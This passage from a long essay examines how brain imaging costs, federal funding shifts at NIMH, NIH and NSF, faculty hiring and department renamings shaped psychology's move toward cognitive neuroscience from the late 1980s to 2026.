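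The 1988 word study used an oxygen tracer that decayed too quickly to come from a distant supplier, so the laboratory made it in the basement with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Raichle worked upstairs among physicists, chemists, engineers, mathematicians, computer scientists, machinists and technicians. They had built their own scanner and used it for 13 years. In a memoir for the Society for Neuroscience, Raichle called the study the culmination of 17 years of work on equipment and methods.

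Averaging brain scans required software that no psychologist working alone could have produced. Single scans were noisy, so some members of the laboratory wanted to average the maps of several people. Others thought brains differed too much in shape for this to work. The head of psychiatry paid for a programmer, and Mark Mintun, a physician with a degree from MIT, spent nearly a year on the program. The first averaged images ended the argument.

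fMRI made things much easier. Many hospitals already had MRI scanners, nobody needed a cyclotron, and researchers gradually wrote analysis packages that others could use free of charge. Discover's *MRI Killed The Radiotracer* gives the advantages of fMRI over PET as lower cost, greater safety and more versatility. A psychologist still needed time on a scanner, a physicist to keep the images usable, and months of learning how to correct for head movement, align different brains and fit the model. The one-year retraining grants from McDonnell and Pew were about the right length for that.

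Baylor College of Medicine's *Pricing Sheet Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists a $500 fee for training someone to use the scanner independently and a 15 per cent surcharge on sessions where a technologist helps. These fees cover safety and operating the machine. Learning to analyse the data takes far longer, and the main cost is salary.

### Thirty people in a scanner

At Washington University, where the 1988 study took place, the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology (2025) charges federally funded researchers $838 for an hour in a standard research MRI scanner. Suppose a psychologist wants 30 volunteers to spend an hour each on the verb task, and pays them $20 an hour whether or not they are in a scanner:

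| | With fMRI | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, 30 hours at $838 | $25,140 | $0 |
| Payments to volunteers | $600 | $600 |
| **Total** | **$25,740** | **$600** |

The imaging version costs about 43 times as much. For the same money, the psychologist could test nearly 1,300 people on behaviour alone. Phones allow still larger samples. *Revisiting the role of computational neuroimaging in the era of integrative neuroscience* (Loosen, Kato and Gu, 2024) mentions an app through which 20,000 people completed at least one five-minute task.

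Including salaries narrows the gap a great deal. If each study takes $40,000 of a researcher's time, the imaging study costs $65,740 and the behavioural one $40,600, a difference of about 60 per cent. Imaging data usually take longer to analyse, so the true difference is probably larger. The 43-fold difference without salaries matters most to researchers whose salaries are already secure, such as doctoral students on fellowships or professors between grants. They can run a behavioural experiment out of a small departmental budget, but they generally need a grant for an imaging study.

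Prices also depend on where the psychologist works. UMass Chan Medical School's *Service Rates* lists scanner time at $625 an hour, or $920 with a nurse and technical support. The Martinos Center at Massachusetts General Hospital charges internal users with federal funding $695 and outside academics $1,001, according to its *Core Services Fee Schedule*, so researchers at a college without a scanner may have to pay more for the same hour. Brigham Young University subsidises its scanner to support teaching and research, and its *Facility Usage Pricing* has the lowest of these rates, $200. The 30 hours would cost $6,000 at Brigham Young and just over $30,000 for an outside academic at Martinos.

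Thirty people is also a small sample for some purposes. Studies that relate differences between people's brains to differences in their behaviour may need hundreds or thousands. One method used in such studies measures how activity in different areas rises and falls together. Its most cost-effective scan lasts about 30 minutes a person, according to a summary in The Transmitter's *Brain imaging*. Scanning 1,000 people for that long would cost $419,000 in scanner fees at the St. Louis rate. One article listed in Spectrum's *fMRI* objects to demanding such large samples of every study of this kind, because researchers use small studies to try out new ways of scanning.

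### From four papers to a plateau

fMRI spread despite these costs. After the four papers of 1992, the number grew quickly, and when Raichle searched the medical database PubMed for "fMRI" in about 2014, he found more than 21,000. That is an average of nearly 1,000 a year, though most must have appeared late in the period.

Narrower searches suggest that the growth has since ended. Sun, Yang and Xia counted 4,726 articles published between 1994 and 2024 on task-based fMRI, in which people do something in the scanner. The annual number peaked at 271 in 2013. In The Transmitter's *Trend analysis*, which covers neuroscience publications more broadly, fMRI is the most common methods term, with 16,670 publications. But in 2024 it appeared in only 542, behind the 690 for EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The fMRI total averages about 505 a year from 1992 to 2024. Since there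 were very few papers in the early 1990s, some years before 2024 must have had more than 542.

The searches use different terms and databases, so their totals do not form a single series. They also include work by radiologists, neurologists and psychiatrists. They show that a psychologist who learned fMRI in the late 1990s was entering a rapidly growing field, but not how many psychologists did so.

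### Keeping the scanner busy

A scanner needs a service contract, a shielded room and staff however many people book it, so it costs almost as much to own when idle as when busy. Suppose these costs come to $900,000 a year. If researchers book 1,500 hours, the department can cover its costs by charging $600 an hour. If some researchers go back to purely behavioural work and bookings fall by a third, it has to charge $900. The remaining users budgeted their grants at the old price, so some may leave too.

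This gives everyone with a stake in the scanner a reason to want more imaging studies. At Baylor College of Medicine, an hour of scanning costs $580, or $415 for those who use more than 80 hours, which rewards laboratories for concentrating on imaging. Independent users must also renew their certification every year, which costs $500 for a laboratory with one such user. A psychologist who spends two years on behavioural experiments must either keep paying for certification or requalify to scan again. A new colleague who scans helps pay for the machine, which a department may consider when it hires.

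Price lists are evidence of these incentives, but they don't show how strongly departments responded. A centre can also fill some empty hours by renting its scanner to companies, which in St. Louis pay $1,422 an hour instead of $838. The incentives should be strongest where a psychology department has paid for its own machine and has no hospital nearby to share it.

Shared data now let psychologists study brain images without a scanner of their own. Loosen and colleagues point out that equipment costs limit access for smaller institutions, and describe several large collections of brain images that researchers elsewhere can use. They list the Human Connectome Project and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study as fully open. UK Biobank requires an application and ethical approval, and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative is open to qualified researchers. A psychologist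 at a small college can study thousands of brains without paying for scanning, and her department is under no pressure to keep a scanner in use.

These collections are most useful for comparing people, for instance by age, illness or test scores. The original investigators chose the tasks, and nobody can add a control condition afterwards. If a collection includes the abstract-or-concrete judgement but not the alphabetical one, the psychologist still has to book a scanner to separate meaning from effort in the way Gabrieli and colleagues described.

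## Federal money and the Decade of the Brain

A psychologist who wanted to scan thirty people generally needed a federal grant. In the United States, the most likely sources were the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which rejoined the much larger National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1992, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIH's budget doubled, starting eight years after President George H. W. Bush declared the 1990s the Decade of the Brain. The increase covered the whole agency, including its work on cancer and heart disease. Even so, the Decade of the Brain sometimes gets the credit. *Why Wait?*, an article on neuroscience education, says NIH's funding doubled as a result of Bush's declaration.

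### A resolution without a budget

The House of Representatives approved the Decade of the Brain on 29 June 1989 and the Senate on 13 July, and it became law on 25 July. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-58* (1989) consists of twenty clauses of justification and one sentence with legal force. In the clauses, Congress estimated that brain disorders affected fifty million Americans and cost $305 billion a year. It praised PET and magnetic resonance imaging for letting researchers observe the living brain, and it listed psychology among the disciplines that study the brain. The final sentence named the decade and asked the president to issue a proclamation. The law provided no money; Congress funds agencies through separate appropriations laws each year.

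Bush issued *Proclamation 6158* almost a year later, on 17 July 1990. He called on officials and the public to observe the decade with "appropriate programs, ceremonies, and activities" (Bush, 1990). He said the purpose was to make the public more aware of the benefits of brain research.

The resolution's main champion was Silvio Conte, a Republican congressman from Massachusetts. Neuroscientists' professional society had also set up a lobbying committee in 1980. Papers at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library include endorsements from government officials, interest groups and private citizens. Patient organisations welcomed the proclamation, but they wanted treatments for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and had no particular reason to care how psychologists studied memory.

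Their enthusiasm soon faded. Ten months into the decade, Morgan interviewed Sue Levi-Pearl, research director of the Tourette Syndrome Association, for *Voluntary Groups Are Mixed On Whether Decade Of The Brain Will Boost Funding*. Levi-Pearl had expected Congress to double or triple the money for neurology, but had seen "lots of talk and no dollars". Her association's 28,000 members had given $350,000 for research the previous year, a tiny amount compared with the federal budget.

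Researchers were also short of money. The Institute of Medicine and National Academy of Sciences' *Discovering the Brain* (1992), a book based on a symposium held in the month of Bush's proclamation, warned young scientists that fewer than one in four grant proposals might succeed. The White House science office had set up a group to write a ten-year research plan. One of its eight priority areas was education, learning and memory, so the plan included some of psychology's subjects. But about twenty federal agencies funded research on the brain and behaviour, and according to Hoffheimer's 1992 letter *Underfunded Area*, they were not used to working together and some felt threatened by the idea. Conte, who had supported the effort, had also died by then.

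The resolution may have affected psychologists more through its symbolism. In *The "Decade of the Brain"*, the president of the American Psychological Society, now the Association for Psychological Science (APS), urged the society to recruit more behavioural neuroscientists and asked whether psychology departments were giving brain research enough support. The column expresses only one president's aspiration, but it shows a leading psychologist treating the resolution as a reason to move towards neuroscience before it had brought anyone a grant.

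### Growth that began before the Decade

NIMH's budget was already growing fast when Congress passed the resolution. The figures below come from NIMH's *Appropriations History* and are not adjusted for inflation; the 2005 figure is an estimate. A federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal years | NIMH budget at start and end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
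| 1980–1986 | $188 million to $242 million | 4.3% |
| 1986–1989 | $242 million to $385 million | 16.7% |
| 1989–1992 | $385 million to $560 million | 13.3% |
| 1992–1998 | $560 million to $748 million | 4.9% |
| 1998–2003 | $748 million to $1,341 million | 12.4% |
| 2003–2005 | $1,341 million to $1,412 million | 2.6% |

Budget growth slowed slightly for three years after 1989, then fell to under 5 per cent a year for most of the decade. If the Decade of the Brain had brought in new money, growth should have picked up. Budget totals cannot rule out that the resolution kept growth from slowing sooner, but they provide no evidence that it started the boom.

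The second boom was across NIH as a whole. Sekar (2024), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, puts the agency's budget at $13.7 billion in the 1998 fiscal year and $27.2 billion in 2003. Three of the five annual increases came after the 1990s. The budget of NIMH, the institute that mattered most to psychologists, rose by 79 per cent over the same five years, while NIH's rose by 99 per cent, so NIMH's share of the agency's budget fell.

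Budget totals do not show how NIMH divided its money between research on the brain and research on behaviour, but its outgoing director addressed that question in a 1994 APS column, *NIMH Grants to the Behavioral Sciences*. NIMH's research budget had grown by 85 per cent after inflation since 1982, and the director wrote that the gains had "benefitted all fields", including basic behavioural science. Basic behavioural science here means the study of how people or animals think and act, using only behavioural evidence and without a direct clinical aim.

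By 1994, though, psychologists suspected that NIMH was favouring neuroscience. The share of applications that won a grant had fallen from 28 per cent in 1992 to 19 per cent in 1993. The director blamed this on the many multi-year grants from the late 1980s that NIMH was still paying for, and on Congress, which wanted NIMH to spend 15 per cent of its budget on mental health services research, up from 12 per cent. Reaching that target took about 80 per cent of the new money for 1994. According to the director, basic neuroscience was having the hardest time of all that year, and NIMH had just funded two new behavioural research centres, in Wisconsin and North Carolina.

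The director had an obvious motive to reassure worried applicants, but some of the column's claims, such as the two new centres, were easy to check. The column also reported that psychologists and other behavioural scientists led most of NIMH's grants in neuroscience as well as in behavioural science. This complicates any account of one field taking another's money, because growth in neuroscience funding meant more money for many psychologists, provided that they were willing to study the brain.

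Congress was also interested in behavioural research. In 1990, the year of Bush's proclamation, the Senate's appropriations committee recommended that behavioural and social research receive about 10 per cent of NIH's budget. According to *NIH behavioral and social sciences research support* (2017), the committee reasoned that behaviour might contribute to about half of all premature deaths. The same history concludes that NIH has often underfunded the behavioural sciences.

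The split between the two is hard to measure because it depends on how agencies label research. The Scientist's *What the Federal Government Spends on Neuroscience* (1990) lists agencies' own estimates, which add up to about $1.47 billion. NIMH's estimate is $390 million, or 89 per cent of its entire research budget for that year. Either the agency counted a great deal of behavioural and clinical research as neuroscience, or it calculated the two figures differently. Comparisons of "neuroscience funding" over time have to allow for how loosely the label is used.

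### A programme for the healthy brain

The National Science Foundation reported only $40 million of neuroscience spending in 1990, but the agency mattered to psychologists because it funded basic science and did not ask applicants to study an illness. In 2001 it began a programme specifically for cognitive neuroscience, with Steven Breckler as founding director. NSF's *History* described the field as already influential and close to maturity. So NSF was joining a movement that was more than a decade old, and private foundations had long been paying for centres and training.

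NSF's description of the programme covered brain scanning, electrical recording and magnetic stimulation of the brain, but also experimental psychology, studies of patients with brain damage and computational modelling. NSF hoped that precise data on where and when brain activity occurred would inform models of how people think and behave. At least as described, the programme was meant to use brain data to answer psychologists' questions. It also gave a psychologist who studied memory in healthy people a reason to add a brain measure, because that opened up another source of grants.

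### NIMH reorganises

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who had studied the neurobiology of social behaviour, became NIMH's director in 2002. The doubling of NIH's budget ended the following year. By 2005, NIMH's budget was growing by 2 per cent a year or less, below inflation, and the institute expected to fund about 559 new research projects, down from 630 the year before.

According to *Hitting the Bricks*, a February 2005 APS magazine cover story, NIMH spent about $400 million of its $1.3 billion budget for 2003 on basic research. About $40 million of that, or 3 per cent of the whole budget, went to basic behavioural research, yet this made NIMH the largest federal supporter of basic behavioural science. A small change in NIMH's spending could therefore do serious damage to psychology.

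In December 2003 NIMH convened an advisory group to review its basic research, which reported the following May. Two psychologists in the group later drew different lessons from the review. Richard Davidson, who had led the subgroup on behaviour and neuroscience, said the members recognised that behavioural scientists could no longer responsibly work as if the brain did not exist. Harold Pashler recalled near-unanimous agreement that purely behavioural studies were often the most illuminating. He thought it would be short-sighted to push researchers into adding neural measures, which were nearly always expensive and sometimes not much help. Both could have been right, because a psychologist can take account of what is known about the brain without scanning anyone.

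Agres's *NIMH shifts research priorities* reports that the new structure took effect on 1 October 2004. NIMH went from three research divisions to five and abolished the Behavioral Sciences Research Branch, which had handled basic behavioural grants. Some of the branch's work went to a new Division of Neuroscience and Basic Behavioral Science. Other topics, including cognitive development and the regulation of emotion, went to two mainly clinical divisions. At the same time, NIMH increased support for research that linked behaviour to neuroscience or genetics, and for research that turned basic findings into treatments.

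#### How the percentile rule worked

NIMH could fund less behavioural research without changing its reviewers' opinion of it. Committees of outside scientists, called study sections, scored each application, and the institute ranked it against the others that the same committee had reviewed over three rounds. Under Insel, NIMH promised to fund every application ranked in the top 12 per cent. The next 8 per cent went into a common pool, from which the institute could choose according to its priorities.

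Suppose one committee reviews 100 behavioural applications and another reviews 100 that involve the brain. NIMH funds the top 12 from each. The next eight from each go into the pool, and there is enough money for eight of those 16. If staff followed the rankings, they would choose four from each committee, and each field would get 16 grants in total. If they always preferred applications with a link to biology, brain research would get 20 grants and behavioural research would get 12, a quarter fewer than before, even though the reviewers' scores were the same.

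The rule still protected the very best behavioural applications, but only if researchers submitted them. Wendy Wood, a psychologist at Duke University, asked a programme officer about renewing a grant on habits and self-control. The officer replied that her work was of minimal interest and that NIMH was mainly funding research on clinical populations. Barbara Wanchisen, who ran a federation of behavioural science societies, had been collecting similar reports. Some researchers were hearing that NIMH had lost interest in their whole area, which she called "elimination". Success rates include only submitted applications, so they would understate the effect of such advice.

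#### Insel's case and the objections

Insel argued that NIMH owed its money to the public, above all to people with mental illness. Doctors lacked reliable tests and treatments for depression, schizophrenia and autism, and the budget was tight. He said congressional staff always asked him what NIMH was doing for people with a particular disease and never asked about basic research. He did not think any discipline was entitled to a fixed share of the budget. He wanted to "nudge the field" of psychology towards biology and public health, and thought other NIH institutes were a better home for some psychologists' work.

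Critics doubted that those other institutes would step in. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences had a mandate from Congress to support basic behavioural research but had no behavioural grants. Alan Kraut, the executive director of APS, accepted that NIMH was under financial pressure. He objected mainly that it was dropping good research before anyone else had agreed to pay for it. Critics also pointed out that NIMH's legal mission, last set out by Congress in 1992, included the study of psychological and social influences on behaviour. Insel replied that Congress would soon revise that language.

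Other objections concerned the science. Richard Shiffrin, who studied memory at Indiana University, argued that without new basic research NIMH would develop treatments from stale ideas, and that these would probably fail. Daniel Gilbert of Harvard University compared the infrastructure of basic science to a tree, which takes minutes to cut down and decades to grow back. He expected whole areas of research to wither because young people would avoid fields without funding.

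Young researchers did have fewer alternatives, and one of them was already adapting. Valerie Purdie-Vaughns, a first-year professor of social psychology at Yale, sent NIMH her first grant proposal in January 2005. She emphasized the links between race, crime and mental health, a subject in which she had only "dabbled" before. She changed her research questions with NIMH's priorities in mind, but the change took her towards mental health and didn't require a brain scanner.

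NIMH said in APS's *Behavioral Research at NIMH* that basic research did not have to include patients or measures of the brain, but that it would give higher priority to behavioural work that drew on biology, contributed to it or was likely to help with mental illness. It pointed out that seven of the eleven researchers its critics had named still had NIMH funding. That is weak evidence, because grants usually last several years and some of these probably dated from before the change. Better evidence was a recently funded study by Jennifer Crocker of the University of Michigan on how people react to threats to their self-worth.

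NIMH steered psychologists towards the brain but never required them to use a brain measure. Behavioural researchers could instead seek funding by studying illness. The $40 million figure covers a single year, so it cannot show whether behavioural funding had been shrinking before 2004. Judged by funding, the reorganisation is still the clearest evidence of absorption from this period, because NIMH both stated a preference for biology and had a way of acting on it. But it came about fifteen years after psychologists began moving into cognitive neuroscience, so it could only have reinforced a shift that was well under way.

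#### After the reorganisation

A few years later, Insel said in an interview for APS's *Opportunities for Psychological Scientists at the National Institute of Mental Health* that the institute's most urgent need from psychologists was help combining their methods with those of neuroscience and clinical research. One aim was to "understand mental events as neural events", an idea the psychologist Gregory Miller later criticised. Insel advised young researchers to learn some neuroscience whatever their background. NIMH had funded 620 new and renewed projects in 2007, up from 599 in 2003, so tight budgets had not yet reduced the number of grants.

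Introducing the interview, the society's president used historical data to show that federal funding for psychology had stayed low for 36 years while funding for the life sciences had risen dramatically. If so, neuroscience did not grow by taking money from a once generous psychology budget.

Insel's appeal to the needs of patients looks weaker given what followed. *The Continuing Decline of Clinical Research on Serious Mental Illnesses at NIMH* reports that support for trials of treatments for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depression fell by 90 per cent between 2003 and 2019. If NIMH had been moving money from basic science to patients, one would expect more of these trials. The decline fits better with a belief that finding cures required understanding the biology first.

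Some critics go further. *How We Got Here*, an essay on the loss of psychotherapy trials, puts the share of NIMH's budget that had moved to neuroscience at about 90 per cent. The article it cites was testing a different claim, that 90 per cent went to *basic* research, which includes behavioural work. By NIMH's own estimate, neuroscience already made up nearly nine-tenths of its budget in 1990. The figure is therefore poor evidence of a shift under Insel, and the fall in treatment trials, which people can count, is much better evidence.

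### Ten billion dollars for neuroscience

Mesa (2025), in *Establishing a baseline*, added up the grants in NIH's neuroscience category and found that the agency's spending on neuroscience outside its own laboratories rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. The category's share of all such grants rose from 17.3 to 28.4 per cent, which implies that grants for other research grew from about $20 billion to $26.5 billion. Consumer prices rose by about 46 per cent over the period, so those other grants lost roughly a tenth of their purchasing power, while neuroscience grants gained about 70 per cent.

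Relatively little of that growth probably reached psychologists studying attention or memory in healthy people. Much of it probably went to research on diseases of old age. Robert Roskoski, who tracks NIH funding of medical schools, found that their grants from the National Institute on Aging rose by 178 per cent between 2011 and 2020. Medical schools also tend to get more money and larger grants than schools of arts and sciences, where many psychologists work. NIH's categories overlap, so one grant can count as both neuroscience and behavioural research.

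The best-known new programme was the BRAIN Initiative, which NIH launched in 2013 to develop better tools for recording and mapping brain activity. It started with $100 million and has paid for more than 1,500 projects. Even its peak budget, about $680 million in 2023, was less than 7 per cent of what NIH spent on neuroscience in 2024.

### Cuts to both fields

The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by about 40 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year and was $321 million in 2025. The main cause was a drop in money from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that scheduled a different sum for the programme each year for ten years. The regular NIH budget did not make up the difference.

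For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIH's budget by about 40 per cent and merge many of its institutes. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA) called the final law a "wholesale rejection" of both proposals in its *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). NIH received $47.493 billion, 1 per cent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The BRAIN Initiative's funding rose by a third, to $429 million, as SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) reported. According to an analysis in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill*, NIMH's budget fell from $2.27 billion to $2.19 billion, although COSSA described nearly every institute's funding as flat or slightly higher.

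Larger budgets did not guarantee more grants. The number of new neuroscience grants fell by 37 per cent in 2025, partly because NIH began to pay for more projects in full up front. An institute with $10 million for new five-year grants that each cost $500,000 a year can start twenty if it pays one year at a time and leaves the remaining costs to later budgets, but only four if it pays for all five years at once. Congress let NIH continue paying up front at the same level in 2026.

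The BRAIN Initiative's recovery may also be brief. Of its $429 million for 2026, $195 million came from the Cures Act, whose funding has now ended. Without a replacement, the programme would have about $234 million for 2027, roughly a third of its peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million. By September 2026 the programme was giving researchers about a month to apply for a new grant, which a former recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

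Behavioural scientists face a more basic threat, because the administration wants to close NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. President Trump's April 2026 budget request for fiscal year 2027 included no money for it. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reported in *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026) that NSF began to dismantle the directorate within hours of the request. NSF planned to move staff, and any grants that matched the administration's priorities, to other parts of the agency. On 17 August it announced twelve calls for basic research proposals, and COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) noted that none was for this directorate.

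The closure would hurt cognitive neuroscientists too. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) estimates that the directorate normally funds more than 60 per cent of social and psychological research in the United States, including cognitive neuroscience. Adding a brain scan to a psychology experiment therefore does not protect its funding at NSF, but it may still help at NIH, where several large institutes fund neuroscience. Psychologists who study healthy people through behaviour alone have fewer sources of funding, because NIMH has given such work low priority since 2004.

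Scientists in other fields have defended the directorate. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) posted a letter in which organisations whose members get most of their NSF money elsewhere in the agency called the directorate's work indispensable. In November 2026 a group of researchers and faculty sued NSF, arguing that it had acted unilaterally and broken the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

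## Jobs, department names and the prestige of brain data

If neuroscience money influenced whom departments hired, it would go on shaping psychology long after the grants ended. A federal grant usually lasts a few years, but a tenured psychologist may stay in a department for thirty.

### How a grant becomes a job

American universities add a charge for overheads, such as buildings and administration, to most federal grants. If the charge is 50 per cent, a behavioural researcher who spends $60,000 a year on a project brings the university another $30,000, and a colleague who spends $250,000 on an imaging project brings another $125,000. This isn't profit, because the university has real costs to cover, but a department choosing between two good candidates still has a reason to prefer the one with the more expensive research, as long as somebody will fund it.

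Candidates also care about equipment, because a researcher who has spent five years learning to analyse brain scans needs a scanner nearby. Universities that own one mention it when they recruit. The job advertisement *Assistant Professor position in human cognitive neuroscience at Princeton* lists two MRI scanners among the facilities open to the new professor, along with laboratories for EEG, magnetic stimulation and eye tracking.

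Training can shift hiring toward neuroscience even if no hiring committee prefers it. Laboratories with large grants can support more doctoral students, who later apply for jobs. If imaging researchers grow from 10 to 30 of every 100 applicants and are as good as the rest on average, committees that pick the best applicant for each job will hire about three times as many of them.

Undergraduate demand also creates faculty posts, even without research grants. According to APS Observer's *Identity Shift* (2011), Dartmouth's psychology department expected about 10 students in each class when it started a neuroscience major in the late 1990s. By 2011 it was getting close to 40, and the number of psychology majors had not fallen. Howard Hughes, who had chaired the department, thought many of the neuroscience majors would once have majored in biology. Seton Hall University's job advertisement *Assistant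 Professor of Cognitive or Behavioral Neuroscience* (2025) was for a neuroscientist in the psychology department who could teach core courses in both the psychology and neuroscience majors.

Some departments now look for neuroscientists even when they leave the branch of psychology open. The University of Iowa's *Open-Area Tenure-Track Position at the Rank of Assistant Professor* (2026) invites "innovative neuroscientists working in any area of psychology" and offers a generous startup package. That description would include a social psychologist who scans people's brains but exclude one who relies on questionnaires. Wesleyan University's psychology department (2025) advertised two tenure-track positions at once, both for cognitive neuroscientists. Appointments like these would count towards absorption on the test of people if they were common enough.

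### Counting the advertisements

The best early count of job advertisements covers the years when cognitive neuroscience was establishing itself. In *A comparative survey of job prospects for the period 1991-1996*, Bell and Goodie (1997) sorted 5,495 jobs advertised in the APS Observer's employment bulletin. Of these, 2,515 were non-applied, non-clinical jobs for specialists in some branch of experimental psychology.

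| Branch | Advertisements | Share of the 2,515 |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 553 | 22.0% |
| Cognitive | 413 | 16.4% |
| Developmental | 401 | 15.9% |
| Labels beginning with "neuro" | 246 | 9.8% |
| Physiological | 135 | 5.4% |
| Animal, behaviour and learning | 109 | 4.3% |

The "neuro" row is a poor measure of cognitive neuroscience. It includes 104 advertisements for neuropsychologists, who may spend their time assessing patients, and leaves out 41 for "cognitive neuroscience", which Bell and Goodie placed under cognitive psychology. Adding those 41 to the row would raise its share to 11.4 per cent. They make up 1.6 per cent of the total, so few departments advertised for a cognitive neuroscientist by name in the first half of the 1990s, while social psychologists had more than thirteen times as many openings.

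Cognitive psychology was doing well, which Bell and Goodie credited to the cognitive revolution. They suspected that neuroscience was taking over jobs from physiological psychology and the study of perception. If so, some of neuroscience's apparent growth was only relabelling. Their table combines all six years, though, so it can't show whether neuroscience posts were increasing. They also warned that few advertisements need not mean poor prospects. Of eight recent graduates of one programme in the analysis of behaviour, two had tenure-track posts and four had postdoctoral ones, because few people were competing for the jobs.

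Later figures are harder to compare because one post can appear under several areas. Psychologists began a shared online list of jobs in the 2007–08 season, and Thornton analysed its tenure-track posts, which users file under eleven areas. In *Psych Jobs 2025-2026*, a job at Baker University that includes some teaching of behavioural neuroscience appears under behavioural, developmental, neuroscience and open-area posts. A count of the neuroscience posts would include it in full, although the new professor will also teach introductory psychology and research methods. A fair comparison with the 1990s would need one person to read the advertisements and sort them by a fixed rule, as Bell and Goodie did.

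### Why departments changed their names

Department names leave a clearer record, and several chairs explained their reasons at the time or soon afterwards.

| University | New name | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1999 | Psychological and Brain Sciences | "Psychology" seemed old-fashioned and hid the science, and many staff were moving towards brain research |
| Indiana, 2003 | Psychological and Brain Sciences | Psychology had broadened, and the department did not want to be cut off from new advances |
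| Duke, about 2006 | Psychology and Neuroscience | A merger would help two departments work together |
| Brown, 2010 | Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences | Two departments were studying the same questions in complementary ways |
| Washington University, 2015 | Psychological and Brain Sciences | Many staff already studied the brain, and prospective students should know it |
| Georgia Tech, 2026 | Psychological and Brain Sciences | The old name did not convey the range of work, and the new one would be more visible and closer to other universities' |

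Dartmouth's psychology department changed its name for reasons of both image and substance. Hughes told APS Observer that he and a colleague wanted a name with "a little more luster". Some parents had refused to believe that a psychology student could also prepare for medical school. Brain research was also growing in the department. Dartmouth had won one of the first McDonnell-Pew centres ten years earlier, and Hughes said the new name described what the department was becoming.

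Indiana's chair, Linda Smith, still regarded behaviour as the "central lynchpin" of the subject, but she worried that neuroscience, robotics and other fast-growing areas would pull the department apart unless a broader name held them together. Deanna Barch, the chair at Washington University, where Petersen and Posner had done their early PET work, also stressed a shared identity. In *Psychology department updates image with new name, proposed new major*, Seekings quoted her saying that everyone in the department would still call themselves a psychologist. She also wanted the name to convey that the department's work was quantitative, a description that would also fit mathematical psychology done without brain data.

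Duke's merger joined a department of social and health psychology to one that studied the brain. Brown's instead combined psychology with cognitive science, so the university lost one of the few separate departments of cognitive science. The new department's name kept "cognitive" and "linguistic" and did not mention the brain, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to neuroscience.

Two large European research institutions moved the same way as Duke. The Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, which Donald Broadbent and later Alan Baddeley had directed, was renamed the Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in 1998. In 2004 the Max Planck Society merged its Institute for Psychological Research in Munich with its Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience in Leipzig to form the Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Psychology lost a separate institute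 in that merger. We can't tell from the new names alone whether the researchers at either institution changed their questions.

Georgia Tech's case shows how little may change when a department is renamed. *Introducing the School of Psychological and Brain Sciences* (2026) lists five research areas, among them ageing, engineering psychology and the psychology of work. Only one of the five has the brain in its title. According to the school's FAQ, *School of Psychological and Brain Sciences* (2026), its research focus, degree titles and course requirements all stay the same. The school hoped the new name would bring more visibility and "stronger alignment with peer institutions".

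The University of California, Irvine, gave nearly the same reasons for going back to "Psychology". In UC Irvine's *Department changes name to Psychology*, the chair, Nicholas Scurich, expected the name to help recruit students, bring the department into line with its peers and make it easier for the public to recognise. The old name was "Psychological Science", so the change was not a retreat from neuroscience. But if two universities can choose different names to resemble their peers, that reason is weak evidence of where psychology is going.

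Most departments had kept their names when Roberta Klatzky, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, went through the affiliations that APS members had supplied. In *When it Comes to Department Name, 'Psychology' Is #1*, written soon after the Observer's 2011 article, she reported that "Psychology" won "by a long shot". Departments that did change their names often added "science", "brain", "mind" or "behavior". Klatzky counted members, so big departments affected the results more than small ones.

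A department could also gain standing from a name that didn't mention the brain. The University of Missouri's psychology department became the Department of Psychological Sciences in the late 1990s. A few years later, its former chair David Geary noticed that administrators increasingly grouped it with the natural sciences when they presented the university's research. Departments may have wanted neuroscience partly for the standing of a science, and Missouri's gained some of that standing by changing its name.

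### Lilienfeld's objection and the argument over hiring

In APS Observer's *Letter to the Editor*, Scott Lilienfeld, a clinical psychologist at Emory University, objected to adding "brain science" or "neuroscience" to department names, though he did not mind "Psychological Science". He argued that the phrase "psychology and brain science" suggests the mind is separate from the brain, an idea psychologists had spent much of their history fighting. He also argued that it treats one level of explanation as a separate subject. Culture affects behaviour too, he said, but nobody would name a "Department of Psychology and Cultural Influences".

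His first reason is weaker. "And" can join overlapping subjects, and a student in such a department will probably learn early on that the mind depends on the brain. The second is harder to answer, since the new names do single out one level. Lilienfeld accepted that the names might help to recruit good students and staff in neuroscience. That is part of the problem for the rest of psychology, because if a department with a fixed number of posts hires more neuroscientists, it has fewer places for everyone else.

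He took up hiring directly in a 2016 article with Seth Schwartz, Alan Meca and Katheryn Sauvigné in *American Psychologist*. They welcomed the growth of neuroscience but argued that it was no reason to neglect other branches of psychology. Two psychologists replied. Tryon (2016), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, wrote that a large literature they had not cited made their argument about levels obsolete. He argued that neural network models could already explain nearly all psychological phenomena, so separate levels were unnecessary. Arthur Staats, who was closer to their side, objected that many neural explanations of behaviour treat a correlation as a cause.

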